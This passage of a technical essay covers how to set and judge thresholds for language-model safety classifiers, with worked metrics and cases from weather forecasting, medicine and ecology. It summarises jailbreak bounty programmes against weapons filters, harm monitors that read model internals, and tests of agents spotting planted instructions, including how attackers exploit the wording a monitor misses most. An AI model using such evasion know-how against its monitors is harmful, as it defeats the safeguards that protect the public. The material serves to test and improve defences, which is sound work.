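The F1 score for Finley's tornado forecasts is 56/151 = 0.37. Correct negatives aren't part of the F1 calculation, so the 2,680 times he correctly forecast no tornado don't affect the score. A second measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. The developer sets the threshold so that a chosen share of benign cases, such as 1%, scores above it, and reports the share of harmful cases that also scores above it.

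That recall and Youden's J depend only on the true-positive and false-positive rates, so they stay the same when harmful cases become rarer, as long as the kinds of case stay the same. Precision, F1, the Heidke score and accuracy all change. The precision formula shows why most clearly when we write it in odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [true-positive rate / false-positive rate]

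The running example catches 50% of harmful requests and flags 1% of benign ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 50. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a flag raises those odds from 1:999 to about 1:20. For half of its flags to be correct at that prevalence, the classifier would need a true-positive rate 999 times its false-positive rate. The next table shows the same operating point at different prevalences.

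| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Heidke | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74.5% | 98% | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 94.1% | 85% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 98.5% | 34% | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | 98.95% | 4.8% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts would report an F1 of 0.66 for a filter whose F1 in real traffic is 0.09. An acceptance criterion based on F1 or precision therefore has to include the prevalence of harmful prompts at which it applies.

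Youden's J avoids this problem, but it is almost the same as recall when events are rare and false-positive rates are low, as CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* points out. Finley's forecasts had a J of 0.52 and a recall of 0.55. If the false-positive rate in the running example doubled to 2%, J would fall by only 0.01, but the filter would wrongly flag another 10,000 requests per million.

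### What maximising J assumes

Researchers also often choose the threshold where J is highest. With the normal distributions of the running example, that threshold is 1.163, halfway between the average benign and harmful scores. At that threshold, the filter catches 88% of harmful requests and flags 12% of benign ones, so J rises from 0.49 to 0.76. In a million requests, it would catch 878 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag about 122,000 benign ones, giving a precision of 0.7%.

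Few people would call this the best threshold for a chatbot, and writing J out in counts shows how it comes about:

J = 1 − (misses / harmful cases) − (false alarms / benign cases)

With 1,000 harmful cases and 999,000 benign ones, each extra miss lowers J by 1/1,000 and each extra false alarm lowers it by 1/999,000. Maximising J therefore treats one miss as equivalent to 999 false alarms, which is (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

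Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, derives this result and uses it to show that J treats the two errors as equally undesirable only when half of the cases are positive, contrary to a common belief that Youden himself stated. At a prevalence of 25%, maximising J treats one miss as being as bad as three false alarms. At 75%, it treats one false alarm as being as bad as three misses. Separate J-optimal thresholds for men and women would therefore imply that a missed lung cancer matters less in men because the disease is more common in men. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist holding that view.

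J can also give misses too little weight. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It uses data from 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. Maximising J would treat a missed cancer as about as bad as one unnecessary major operation. Doctors often recommend a threshold of a 10% chance of malignancy, which treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

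Smits accepts that J can suit screening for a rare disease. A positive result there may mean only a visit to a doctor, so it can be reasonable to accept very many false alarms for each case found. A quick first stage like the one in Claude Code's monitor is similar, because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

### Four ways to set a threshold

Every threshold implies that one miss is as bad as some number of false alarms, even if nobody chose that number. The number comes from the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. If lowering the threshold slightly would catch one more harmful request for every 67 extra false alarms, a developer who leaves the threshold where it is values a miss at about 67 false alarms. The table applies this to the running example, at a prevalence of 0.1%.

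| How the threshold is set | Harmful caught | Benign flagged | Precision | False alarms that equal one miss | Net benefit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.5 | 3.5% | 0.002% | 66% | 1 | 35 |
| Maximum F1 | 19% | 0.07% | 22% | 9 | 184 |
| False-alarm budget of 0.1% | 22% | 0.1% | 18% | 11 | 212 |
| False-alarm budget of 1% | 50% | 1% | 4.8% | 67 | 400 |
| Minimum cost, one miss = 100 false alarms | 57% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 100 | 412 |
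| Maximum J | 88% | 12% | 0.7% | 999 | −345 |

(The last column assumes throughout that a miss really is as bad as 100 false alarms. The explanation of net benefit comes below.)

Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, which makes 0.5 a natural default threshold. If the output is the true probability of harm, this threshold gives the highest accuracy and treats missed harmful requests and flagged benign requests as equally bad. In the example, it catches 35 of the 1,000 harmful requests. But developers often train on equal numbers of harmful and benign cases without correcting the scores for real traffic. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to 1.163 on the example's scale, which is also the threshold that maximizes J, and the filter flags 12% of benign requests. Depending on the mix of training data, the same default can therefore miss almost all harmful requests or flag more benign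 requests than users would tolerate.

**Maximising F1** gives a strict threshold, because F1 penalises false alarms heavily when harm is rare. F1 is highest when the filter flags every request whose probability of harm exceeds half of the best achievable F1, so the weight it gives a miss relative to a false alarm depends on how good the classifier is. One miss counts as much as nine false alarms for the running example, but only about three for the better classifier with an AUROC of 0.99. Hand found the same flaw in AUROC.

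Van Calster and colleagues object to F1 on more general grounds. They check 32 performance measures for two properties. First, wrong probabilities should not score better on average than the correct ones. Second, a measure should either assess only statistical performance or properly account for the costs of errors. F1 is the only one of the 32 that has neither property. Accuracy also lacks the first, except at a threshold of 0.5. In the example, with a threshold at a 1% chance of harm, the filter's accuracy is 98.4% when its probabilities are correct. Dividing them all by 100 would raise its accuracy to 99.9%, even though the filter would then flag almost nothing.

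**Minimum expected cost.** Here the developer states how many false alarms are as bad as one miss and picks the threshold with the lowest total. If the scores are true probabilities, there is nothing to search for. Flagging a request is worthwhile when

probability of harm > 1 / (1 + false alarms that equal one miss)

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the filter should flag any request with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. People already had this idea in Finley's day. Murphy quotes Nichols, a contributor to the debate, who argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather forecast.

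If the scores aren't true probabilities, the developer can choose the threshold with the lowest total loss on the calibration set, as long as the two error rates are weighted by the prevalence expected in use. Google DeepMind used weights of this kind to choose the threshold for its cyberattack probe.

Net benefit uses the same exchange rate to decide whether a classifier is worth having at all. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines it as

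net benefit = true-positive rate × prevalence − false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

where *w* is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one correct flag, here 1/100. A classifier that flags nothing has a net benefit of 0. The minimum-cost threshold catches 569 harmful requests per million and flags 15,664 benign ones, so its net benefit is 569 − 157 = 412 caught attacks per million requests. At maximum J the calculation is 878 − 1,223 = −345, so this filter would be worse than no filter. It is worth using only if a miss is as bad as at least 139 false alarms.

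The idea also goes back to the Finley debate. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce that subtracts the loss from false alarms from the profit on correct forecasts. Researchers now plot net benefit over a range of exchange rates and compare it with treating every patient and treating none. Net benefit combines ranking and calibration in a single measure, which helps when they conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two prostate-cancer models, of which the one with the higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) had less reliable probabilities.

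Even if nobody knows exactly how harmful a missed attack is, a rough estimate of how much worse it is than a false alarm helps in choosing a threshold. In the example, treating a miss as 67 times as bad when the right figure is 100 lowers net benefit by only 3%. Being wrong by a factor of nine, as with the 0.1% budget, loses about half of it. Smits argues that it is enough to know which of the two errors is more important to avoid, but that would be too little here, because every threshold in the table except the default of 0.5 treats a miss as the worse error, and their net benefits range from −345 to 412. For the tumour model, doctors from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which means they considered a missed cancer as bad as anywhere from 1.5 to 19 unnecessary operations. When the range is that wide, it is best to check whether the classifier passes at both ends.

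The developer can set a **false-alarm budget**, the share of benign cases the filter may flag, and choose the threshold to meet it, as Anthropic has done for its filters. With 10,000 benign calibration cases and a budget of 0.1%, the developer sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten cases above it. This method doesn't require estimates of prevalence or of the harm a miss would cause. It also doesn't require harmful examples, which helps considerably when the available ones are synthetic or out of date.

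Van Calster and colleagues see no basis in decision theory for rules of this type. Their example is a doctor who insists on finding at least 90% of cancers. Meeting that target can require very different thresholds, and lead to very different numbers of unnecessary treatments, depending on the model and the population. Budgets have the same weakness. A 1% budget implies that one miss is as bad as 67 false alarms with the running example's classifier, but 106 with the better one. The objection has less force when the limit is real, such as the number of alerts that staff can check or the rate of refusals at which customers leave. A budget then describes the constraint better than an invented weight for a missed attack would. A developer can still work out the implied ratio of false alarms to misses afterwards, and should reconsider the budget if nobody is willing to defend that ratio.

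### When the threshold isn't known in advance

All four methods assume that the evaluator knows how the classifier will be used. Often a developer must choose a model before the threshold is set, or sells one model to customers who will each set their own. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sorts metrics by whether the threshold is known when the model is chosen, and by whether the system decides each case separately or can flag only a fixed number of cases.

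| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of flags, K |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Net benefit (accuracy if both errors cost the same) | Precision or recall among the K highest-scoring cases |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, AUPRC |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a harmful case as 1 and a benign one as 0. Flores and colleagues rely on a 1966 result that the Brier score equals the expected loss from errors, averaged over all possible relative weights for false alarms and missed harmful cases, if users treat the classifier's scores as probabilities and set their thresholds to match their own weights. Log loss is a similar average that puts more emphasis on situations where one type of error matters much more than the other.

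They argue that most real uses belong in the bottom-left cell and that researchers mostly report metrics from the other cells. They used a language model to classify 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in more than half of the papers on binary classifiers. AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score or log loss.

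The ordinary Brier score would be a poor choice for a safety filter. It weights all probability thresholds from 0 to 1 equally, so only 1% of the weight falls on thresholds where a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over a chosen range of thresholds. A developer who believes that a miss is as bad as 50 to 200 false alarms would average over thresholds from about 0.5% to 2%.

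Flores and colleagues test this on models of breast-cancer risk. Guidelines differ on the risk at which a woman should be offered the preventive drug tamoxifen, with proposed thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. One model had a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263 for its three rivals (lower is better), so it looked clearly worst. When the score was averaged over only the disputed range, the same model had the best score of the four, 0.000545 against 0.000662. Flores and colleagues had trained that model with a 2% threshold in mind and used a single dataset, so the result shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does.

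The table does not include recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which developers of safety filters use constantly. The closest measure is recall among the K highest-scoring cases. When harm is very rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so limiting the share of benign requests flagged is almost the same as limiting the total number of flags. In the running example, a 1% false-positive rate means flagging 1.05% of all traffic.

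### Skill over what is already there

Peirce and Heidke compared forecasts with guessing, and net benefit compares a classifier with flagging everything or nothing. A harm monitor for a language model has a harder baseline to beat, because the model already refuses many harmful requests by itself. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (October 2026) used those refusals as the baseline in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*.

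Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open models and 38 ways of reading harm from a model's internal states. The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that harmful requests looked more innocent and many harmless ones more suspicious. Refusal has only one operating point, because a model either refuses or answers. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set the threshold of the monitor reading its internal states so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. Both then have the same false positive rate, so any difference in harmful prompts caught is a difference in detection.

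Latent Guard, a published monitor that reads the model's state at the end of the user's instruction, caught 23% of harmful prompts. Its J is about 0.19, so it has skill relative to guessing but negative skill relative to the model's own refusals. It did worse than refusal in 13 of the 15 models and better in none. Every internal monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts resembling the training data, so testing on those prompts would not have revealed this weakness.

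The same method did better when it read the state just before the reply begins, catching 44%. The median gain over refusal within a model was 7.4 percentage points, less than the 12 points between the two medians. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier made by Meta, caught about 39%. Some of these gains arise because the researchers identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. When they checked 135 harmful prompts that the search had counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words, so the models' real refusal rate was higher than 32%.

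The choice of harmless prompts used to set the threshold mattered even more. A simple probe trained on 4,000 examples and applied at the end of the instruction roughly tied with refusal when the threshold was set on all 536 harmless prompts. When it was set only on harmless requests with alarming words, such as one for a plan to "assassinate procrastination", the probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than refusal did. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), while the models refused 4% of them. When the threshold was set on those jailbreak-style requests instead, the probe did 8 points worse than refusal. A false-alarm budget therefore means little unless the benign traffic it applies to is specified. The thresholds were also rather imprecise, since each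 depended on about 24 flagged prompts.

In the matched comparison, the monitor replaces refusal, but a developer would normally run both. The monitor then helps only with harmful prompts that it flags and the model would have answered, and it may also add false alarms. The better version of Latent Guard flagged 18% of the harmful prompts counted as answered, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 19%. That is about 12% or 13% of all harmful prompts, so a developer who credited either monitor with every harmful prompt it flagged would overstate its contribution at least threefold.

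## How are the two kinds of measure combined into one rule?

A developer who has an AUROC and a pair of error rates needs a rule for accepting or rejecting a classifier. Such rules take three forms: every metric must meet its required level, a single weighted loss must be low enough, or the developer picks the classifier with the highest detection rate among those that keep false alarms under a set limit.

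### Floors, losses and budgets

A floor rule sets minimum values, such as an AUROC of at least 0.90 and a recall of at least 70% at a false-positive rate of 1%. A classifier that misses any of them fails, however well it does on the others. Adding floors doesn't make a bad classifier more likely to pass, because it must still meet the floor it should fail, but it makes wrong rejections more common. A good classifier with a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests will pass all three only 73% of the time.

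A weighted loss lets a good result on one measure offset a poor result on another. Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms and 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The running example misses 500 harmful requests and wrongly flags 9,990 benign ones, so its loss is 100 × 500 + 9,990 = 59,990. A second filter that caught 90% of harmful requests and flagged 5% of benign ones would have a loss of 100 × 100 + 49,950 = 59,950. The two losses are almost equal, although the second filter wrongly flags five times as many benign requests. The obvious upper limit to set on the loss is 100,000, the loss with no filter.

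A budget rule fixes the false-positive rate for all candidates and picks the one with the highest recall. It is a good way to choose between classifiers, but it always picks one, even if the best candidate catches only 5% of attacks. The rule also needs a minimum recall to serve as an acceptance criterion.

The three rules can give different results for the same classifiers. This table applies them to the four normal-distribution classifiers from the AUROC discussion. The net benefit column uses each classifier's lowest-loss threshold, again counting one miss as equal to 100 false alarms.

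| Classifier | AUROC | AUROC ≥ 0.90 and recall ≥ 70% at 1% | Net benefit per million | Recall within a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.95 | Fails | 412 | 22% |
| Better separated | 0.99 | Passes | 733 | 58% |
| Widely spread | 0.95 | Passes | 660 | 62% |
| Narrowly spread | 0.95 | Fails | 172 | 0.6% |

The better separated classifier ranks first on the weighted loss, but not under the strict budget, where the widely spread one does better. Both meet the floors, which don't rank them. If the developer raised the AUROC floor to 0.97, the rule would reject the classifier that catches the most attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

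### What an AUROC floor adds to a recall floor

AUROC is the average, over all harmful cases, of the share of benign cases that score lower. At a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1%, we can split that average into the harmful cases that the classifier catches and those it misses:

AUROC = recall × C + (1 − recall) × M

Here C is the average share of benign cases that a caught case outscores, and M is the same average for missed cases. The threshold is higher than the scores of 99% of benign cases. A caught case scores above the threshold, so it outscores at least that 99%, and C lies between 0.99 and 1. A missed case scores below the threshold, so it can't outscore the top 1% of benign cases, and M lies between 0 and 0.99.

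**A classifier can have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch no harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.** For example, ten of 1,000 benign cases could score above every harmful case and the other 990 below every one. Only an AUROC above 0.99 guarantees any recall at that false-positive rate. The guaranteed minimum is 1 − (1 − AUROC) / false-positive rate, so an AUROC of 0.995 guarantees 50% recall. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even an AUROC of 0.999 does not guarantee any recall.

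Such a classifier would be peculiar, because its highest scores would all belong to harmless requests. Most people who read an AUROC assume, often without noticing, that a higher score always means higher odds of harm. When that assumption holds, the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the threshold falls, and AUROC guarantees more recall at a low false-positive rate. For an AUROC of 0.95, the worst concave curve rises in a straight line from the origin to 100% recall at a false-positive rate of 10%, then stays flat, which leaves a triangle of area 0.05 above it. Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is therefore 10%. For an AUROC of 0.99, the line reaches 100% recall at a false-positive rate of 2%, so recall at 1% is 50%.

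Real ROC curves aren't always concave, so recall can fall below the minimum that concavity guarantees. For an AUROC of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that minimum is 1%, but the narrowly spread classifier in the table has a recall of 0.6% because its curve isn't concave.

The same equation also works in the other direction, giving a minimum AUROC from an operating point. If a classifier catches 80% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, its AUROC is at least 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79, even if every missed case scores below every benign one. If the curve is concave, the minimum is the area under two straight lines, from the origin to the operating point and from there to the top right corner. That area is (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2, or 0.895 here. The next table gives both directions for some common requirements.

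| Requirement at the threshold | AUROC it implies, any curve | AUROC it implies, concave | AUROC that guarantees it, concave | AUROC that guarantees it, any curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% recall at 1% | 0.495 | 0.745 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 80% recall at 1% | 0.792 | 0.895 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 95% recall at 1% | 0.941 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| 80% recall at 0.1% | 0.799 | 0.900 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 |

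If a rule requires 80% recall at a 1% false positive rate and an AUROC of at least 0.75, the AUROC requirement is redundant, because any classifier that meets the recall floor also meets the AUROC floor. If the ROC curve is concave, an AUROC floor of 0.85 is redundant too.

A higher AUROC floor, such as 0.95, adds a requirement. A classifier with exactly 80% recall then needs M to be at least (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.75, so the harmful cases it misses must still outscore three-quarters of the benign ones on average. That matters if someone may lower the threshold later, or if a loose first stage will pass suspicious cases to a second check. If a filter's threshold stays fixed, the ranking of missed attacks makes no difference. The developer can still use AUROC as a diagnostic in that case, but has little reason to reject a classifier over it.

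### Two floors in ecology

Ecologists have used a two-part rule for years. They commonly screen species distribution models, which predict where a plant or animal occurs from data such as temperature and altitude, by AUROC and by Youden's J, which they call the true skill statistic. Allouche, Tsoar and Kadmon (2006) introduced J to the field in *Assessing the accuracy of species distribution models* as a replacement for kappa, which has the same formula as the Heidke skill score and so depends on prevalence. They modelled 128 species of woody plant in Israel and found that kappa was highest at intermediate prevalence, while J fell steadily as species became more common. Since AUROC behaved similarly, they attributed the fall in J to real ecological differences.

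Later papers set minimum scores. *Forecasting climate change impacts on neotropical Myotis*, a study of bats, averages only the models with an AUROC above 0.8 and a J above 0.5. *Climate Crisis in the Mediterranean Hotspot*, which covers salamanders in southern Türkiye, requires a J above 0.6 and then gives more weight to models with a higher AUROC. *Climate change-driven range losses among bumblebee species are poised to accelerate* sets the minimums at 0.75 for AUROC and 0.4 for J.

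These numbers are weakly justified. The bumblebee study treats a J of 0.4 as the point where a model beats random prediction, but random predictions have an expected J of 0. The bat study calls the quality of models above 0.4 fair and cites Landis and Koch, whose 1977 scale was for agreement between observers.

The two floors also overlap heavily. The concave bound above can be written as (1 + J) / 2, so a model with a J of 0.6 has an AUROC of at least 0.8 if its ROC curve is concave. A model that meets the salamander study's floor for J will therefore nearly always meet the bat study's floor for AUROC. In *Evaluating the predictive performance of presence–absence models*, Abrego and Ovaskainen (2023) compared AUROC with the highest J at any threshold, using data on 68 species of fungi across 5,097 pieces of dead wood. The two measures were so strongly correlated that they advise treating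 them as alternatives.

Two measures this similar can both fail to capture what a safety filter needs. The widely spread and narrowly spread classifiers have the same AUROC and the same maximum J (0.80), so both would pass every one of these ecological screens, even though they perform very differently at strict thresholds.

Abrego and Ovaskainen mainly criticize the habit of calling any model with an AUROC above 0.9 "excellent". One fungus they studied, *Crustomyces subabruptus*, grew on only 10 of the 5,097 pieces of wood. Its model had an AUROC of 0.96, but at a threshold of 5% predicted probability, which they chose arbitrarily, it found only one of the ten. It would therefore be of little use to a conservationist looking for wood to protect. But about 90% of the pieces had predictions below 0.5%, and none of the ten was among them, so the model would be excellent for someone deciding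 which wood can safely be removed.

One recommendation is to report AUROC together with a measure that behaves differently, such as the gap between the average predicted probabilities for occupied and empty pieces (0.02 for one fungus), and to compare the results with what an expert expected beforehand. This is sensible for research but inadequate as an acceptance criterion, because a classifier can beat low expectations and still be too poor to use.

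They also warn that adding many sites where a species obviously can't live pushes AUROC towards 1. The equivalent for a language model is padding the test set with prompts that nobody would mistake for an attack. Suppose a developer adds nine such prompts for each benign prompt in the running example, and all of them score below every harmful one. AUROC rises from 0.95 to 0.995. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while recall stays at 50%. Padding therefore makes both floors easier to meet, so requiring both doesn't protect against it.

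*Paintings predict the distribution of species* compares distribution models for 509 European species built on real climate and terrain with models built on meaningless predictors taken from paintings. Most of the painting models scored well on AUROC and J, sometimes better than the real ones. Both metrics were better at distinguishing the meaningless models when the test locations were chosen to show whether a model transferred to other areas. A harder test set would have been more useful than a higher minimum score or a third metric.

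### Where an AUROC floor should sit

If 0.8 and 0.9 have no general meaning, a developer might try to calculate the right floor for a particular use. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) does this for safety routers. A router predicts how likely each of several language models is to answer a request harmfully, and sends the request to the model with the lowest predicted likelihood. It is worth having only if it leads to less harm than sending every request to one well-chosen model.

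Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests to simulate routers with predictions of known quality. They looked for the AUROC a router needs to match a single model, and the answer depended on how they had chosen that model.

| Models available to the router | Break-even AUROC, rival chosen on training data | Break-even AUROC, rival chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|
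| 2 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 44 | 0.68 | None |

The last cell is empty because, in each part of the test data, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers. Picking that model after seeing the results sets a floor of zero harm, which even a perfect router can only tie. No developer could pick it in advance, so the floor is false, hence the title. This is the same mistake as choosing a threshold on the test data, except that here it makes the alternative look better than it is and leads to wrong rejections.

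Bhatti and Vaddina found that a major routing benchmark chooses its rival in the way shown in the right-hand column. They also found that this choice did no harm in the benchmark's own setting, with its full set of models, but that it mattered on safety data when the test requests came from categories absent from the training data. Their own router had an AUROC of 0.65 on such requests, below every value in the table. Switching to a much larger text-reading model raised it to 0.69, just above the lowest value.

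The break-even point also depends on the shape of the score distributions. At an AUROC of 0.80 and with three models available, a simulated router caused 1.0 percentage point less harm than its rival when the scores of harmful answers were a quarter as spread out as those of harmless ones. When they were four times as spread out, it caused 5.5 points more. The rival was chosen on test data. A fairer choice would shift both figures by the same amount, so the gap of 6.4 points would remain, but which system causes less harm could change. Results also varied a lot between simulated sets of models, and Bhatti and Vaddina give no margins of error.

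Widely spread harmful scores hurt a router, although they helped a filter at strict thresholds. A filter acts on the highest scores, so it works better when some attacks score extremely high, while a router acts on the lowest scores and works worse when some harmful answers score extremely low. The same classifier, with the same AUROC, could therefore be a good filter and a bad router.

Routers apply no threshold, so none of these break-even values can serve as a floor for a filter, but the method carries over. The developer has to name what would happen without the classifier and choose that alternative without looking at the test labels. For a harm monitor, the alternative could be the model's own refusals, as in the comparison by Mishra and colleagues.

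Unreliable labels limit how high a minimum AUROC can be set. The published results came with verdicts from two automated judges, which agreed on 82.8% of answers. A classifier that reproduced one judge's verdicts perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.746 when scored against the other, so a minimum of 0.8 would reject it.

### Floors without AUROC: an eye-screening trial

The trial of IDx-DR is probably the best-known case in which an AI system's developers set minimum scores in advance and then tested against them. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, and tells primary-care staff whether to refer the patient, without a specialist looking at the images. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care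 offices*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and set minimums of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

The system's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, so it met both floors. The decision did not depend on AUROC, and a separate AUROC check was unnecessary because, by the concave bound, any system that met both floors would have an AUROC of at least 0.84.

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. The specificity interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, was entirely above its floor. If the rule had required the lower end of each interval to clear the floor, IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity. An acceptance criterion therefore has to state whether the point estimate or the lower end of the interval must clear the floor.

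### A false-alarm budget plus human attackers

Unlike patients whose retinas are screened by software, people who want help with a weapon will rewrite their requests to get past a filter. Anthropic therefore combined a false-alarm budget with an attack test for its weapons filter, Constitutional Classifiers++. Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions. The last-generation version checked requests and replies separately. The exchange classifier reads each reply together with the request that led to it. The two-stage version puts a smaller model that uses less compute in front of the exchange classifier, and the final version uses an activation probe as the first stage.

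The first three versions used thresholds at which the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In the two-stage version, the second stage flagged 0.1% when run on its own. Because this fixes the flag rate, any remaining difference between these versions is in the attacks they catch.

The first stage of the two-stage version, which used little compute, followed a different rule. Its threshold had to be low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which meant passing about 10% of traffic to the second stage. A recall floor made more sense here than a tight limit on false alarms, because a first-stage false alarm only uses some computing time. The final version's probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

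The three versions were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat's public conversations, but they refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of live queries. The WildChat setting therefore overestimated live refusals by a factor of up to three. The final version flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long shadow deployment, in which it ran silently. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are close if attacks are rare.

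They then tested recall on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information, none of them from people whose attempts had been used in training. With every classifier set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 while using a tiny fraction of the compute. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers. Measuring false positives on general conversation wouldn't reveal this, because questions from chemistry students make up so little of it.

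Combining the probe with the separate classifier worked better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test set, which would normally inflate the result. Equal weights did nearly as well, so the inflation is probably small.

Finally, paid participants tried to break each version by finding a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The vulnerability rate is the number of vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries.

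| Version | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate, but a rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. That calculation treats queries as independent, which they aren't, since one person may send thousands while refining a single idea. The payments and the questions also changed between the exchange classifier and the two-stage version. There is reasonable evidence that the final version is at least as hard to break as the earlier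 ones, but only weak evidence for a precise ranking.

The time needed to find a vulnerability is also informative. The one vulnerability in the final version took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a method that worked for all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found such a method for the two-stage version either, but expert attackers outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Because a result of "none found" depends on who was looking and for how long, an acceptance criterion of this kind has to specify the hours, the attackers' skills and their tools as well as the maximum number of vulnerabilities.

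### Why recall on known attacks isn't enough

Recall over a fixed set of recorded attacks is a risky substitute for an attack programme, although such programmes are slow and expensive. Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, which means they blocked about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. People in a bug bounty programme still found a universal method, one that worked across many questions.

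These results are compatible because recall is an average over the attacks in the set, but an attacker can choose which attack to use. Suppose someone needs answers to eight questions and the filter misses 5% of attacks. If the misses were independent, the chance of getting all eight answers on the first try would be 0.05 to the power of eight, or about one in 26 billion. But if the misses all come from one method that the filter can't recognise, someone who knows that method gets all eight answers, even though recall is still 95%.

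Attackers can also try again. Even if misses were independent, an attacker facing a classifier with 95% recall would have a better-than-even chance of getting at least one request through within 14 attempts. Each refusal also gives them information about what to change. The people who wrote the attacks in a fixed test set didn't have that feedback, because the classifier under test didn't exist yet.

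An average detection rate can mislead. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how often language models working as agents detected malicious instructions planted in material they had been given. One model detected 68% of them overall, but its rate varied with the wording of the attack. It was 99% to 100% for three wordings, 45% for a fourth and 6.7% for a fifth, which was also the most successful attack. An attacker who knew this would use the fifth wording, so the relevant rate would be 6.7%. The tasks also differed between wordings, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

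A more careful experiment let a simulated attacker pick the best wording for each model on half of the recorded runs, then measured the effect on the other half. For GPT-5.4, the detection rate fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. It didn't fall for any other model, because the comparison wording was already the one they noticed least. The attacker could choose from only three to six existing wordings, and a person writing new ones would have more options, so the fall is better read as a minimum for that model. Both experiments tested whether models notice attacks by themselves, but a separate classifier with uneven recall has the same weakness.

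Recall on known attacks is still worth measuring because the test is cheap and repeatable. Evaluators can use it to compare filters under the same limit on false alarms, and to reject those that miss many known attacks before hiring anyone to attack them. A filter that catches nearly all known attacks still has to go through the more expensive test with hired attackers.

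## How much held-out data certifies a classifier, and under what conditions?

The eye-screening system IDx-DR met its sensitivity floor in a trial that couldn't rule out a true sensitivity below that floor. A developer can avoid this problem by accepting a classifier only if the upper end of a confidence interval for its error rate is below a stated limit. A classifier that passes this test has a certificate, which is a claim that its error rate is below the limit. If its true error rate is above the limit, it will pass at most, say, 5% of the time.

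### Counting the cases

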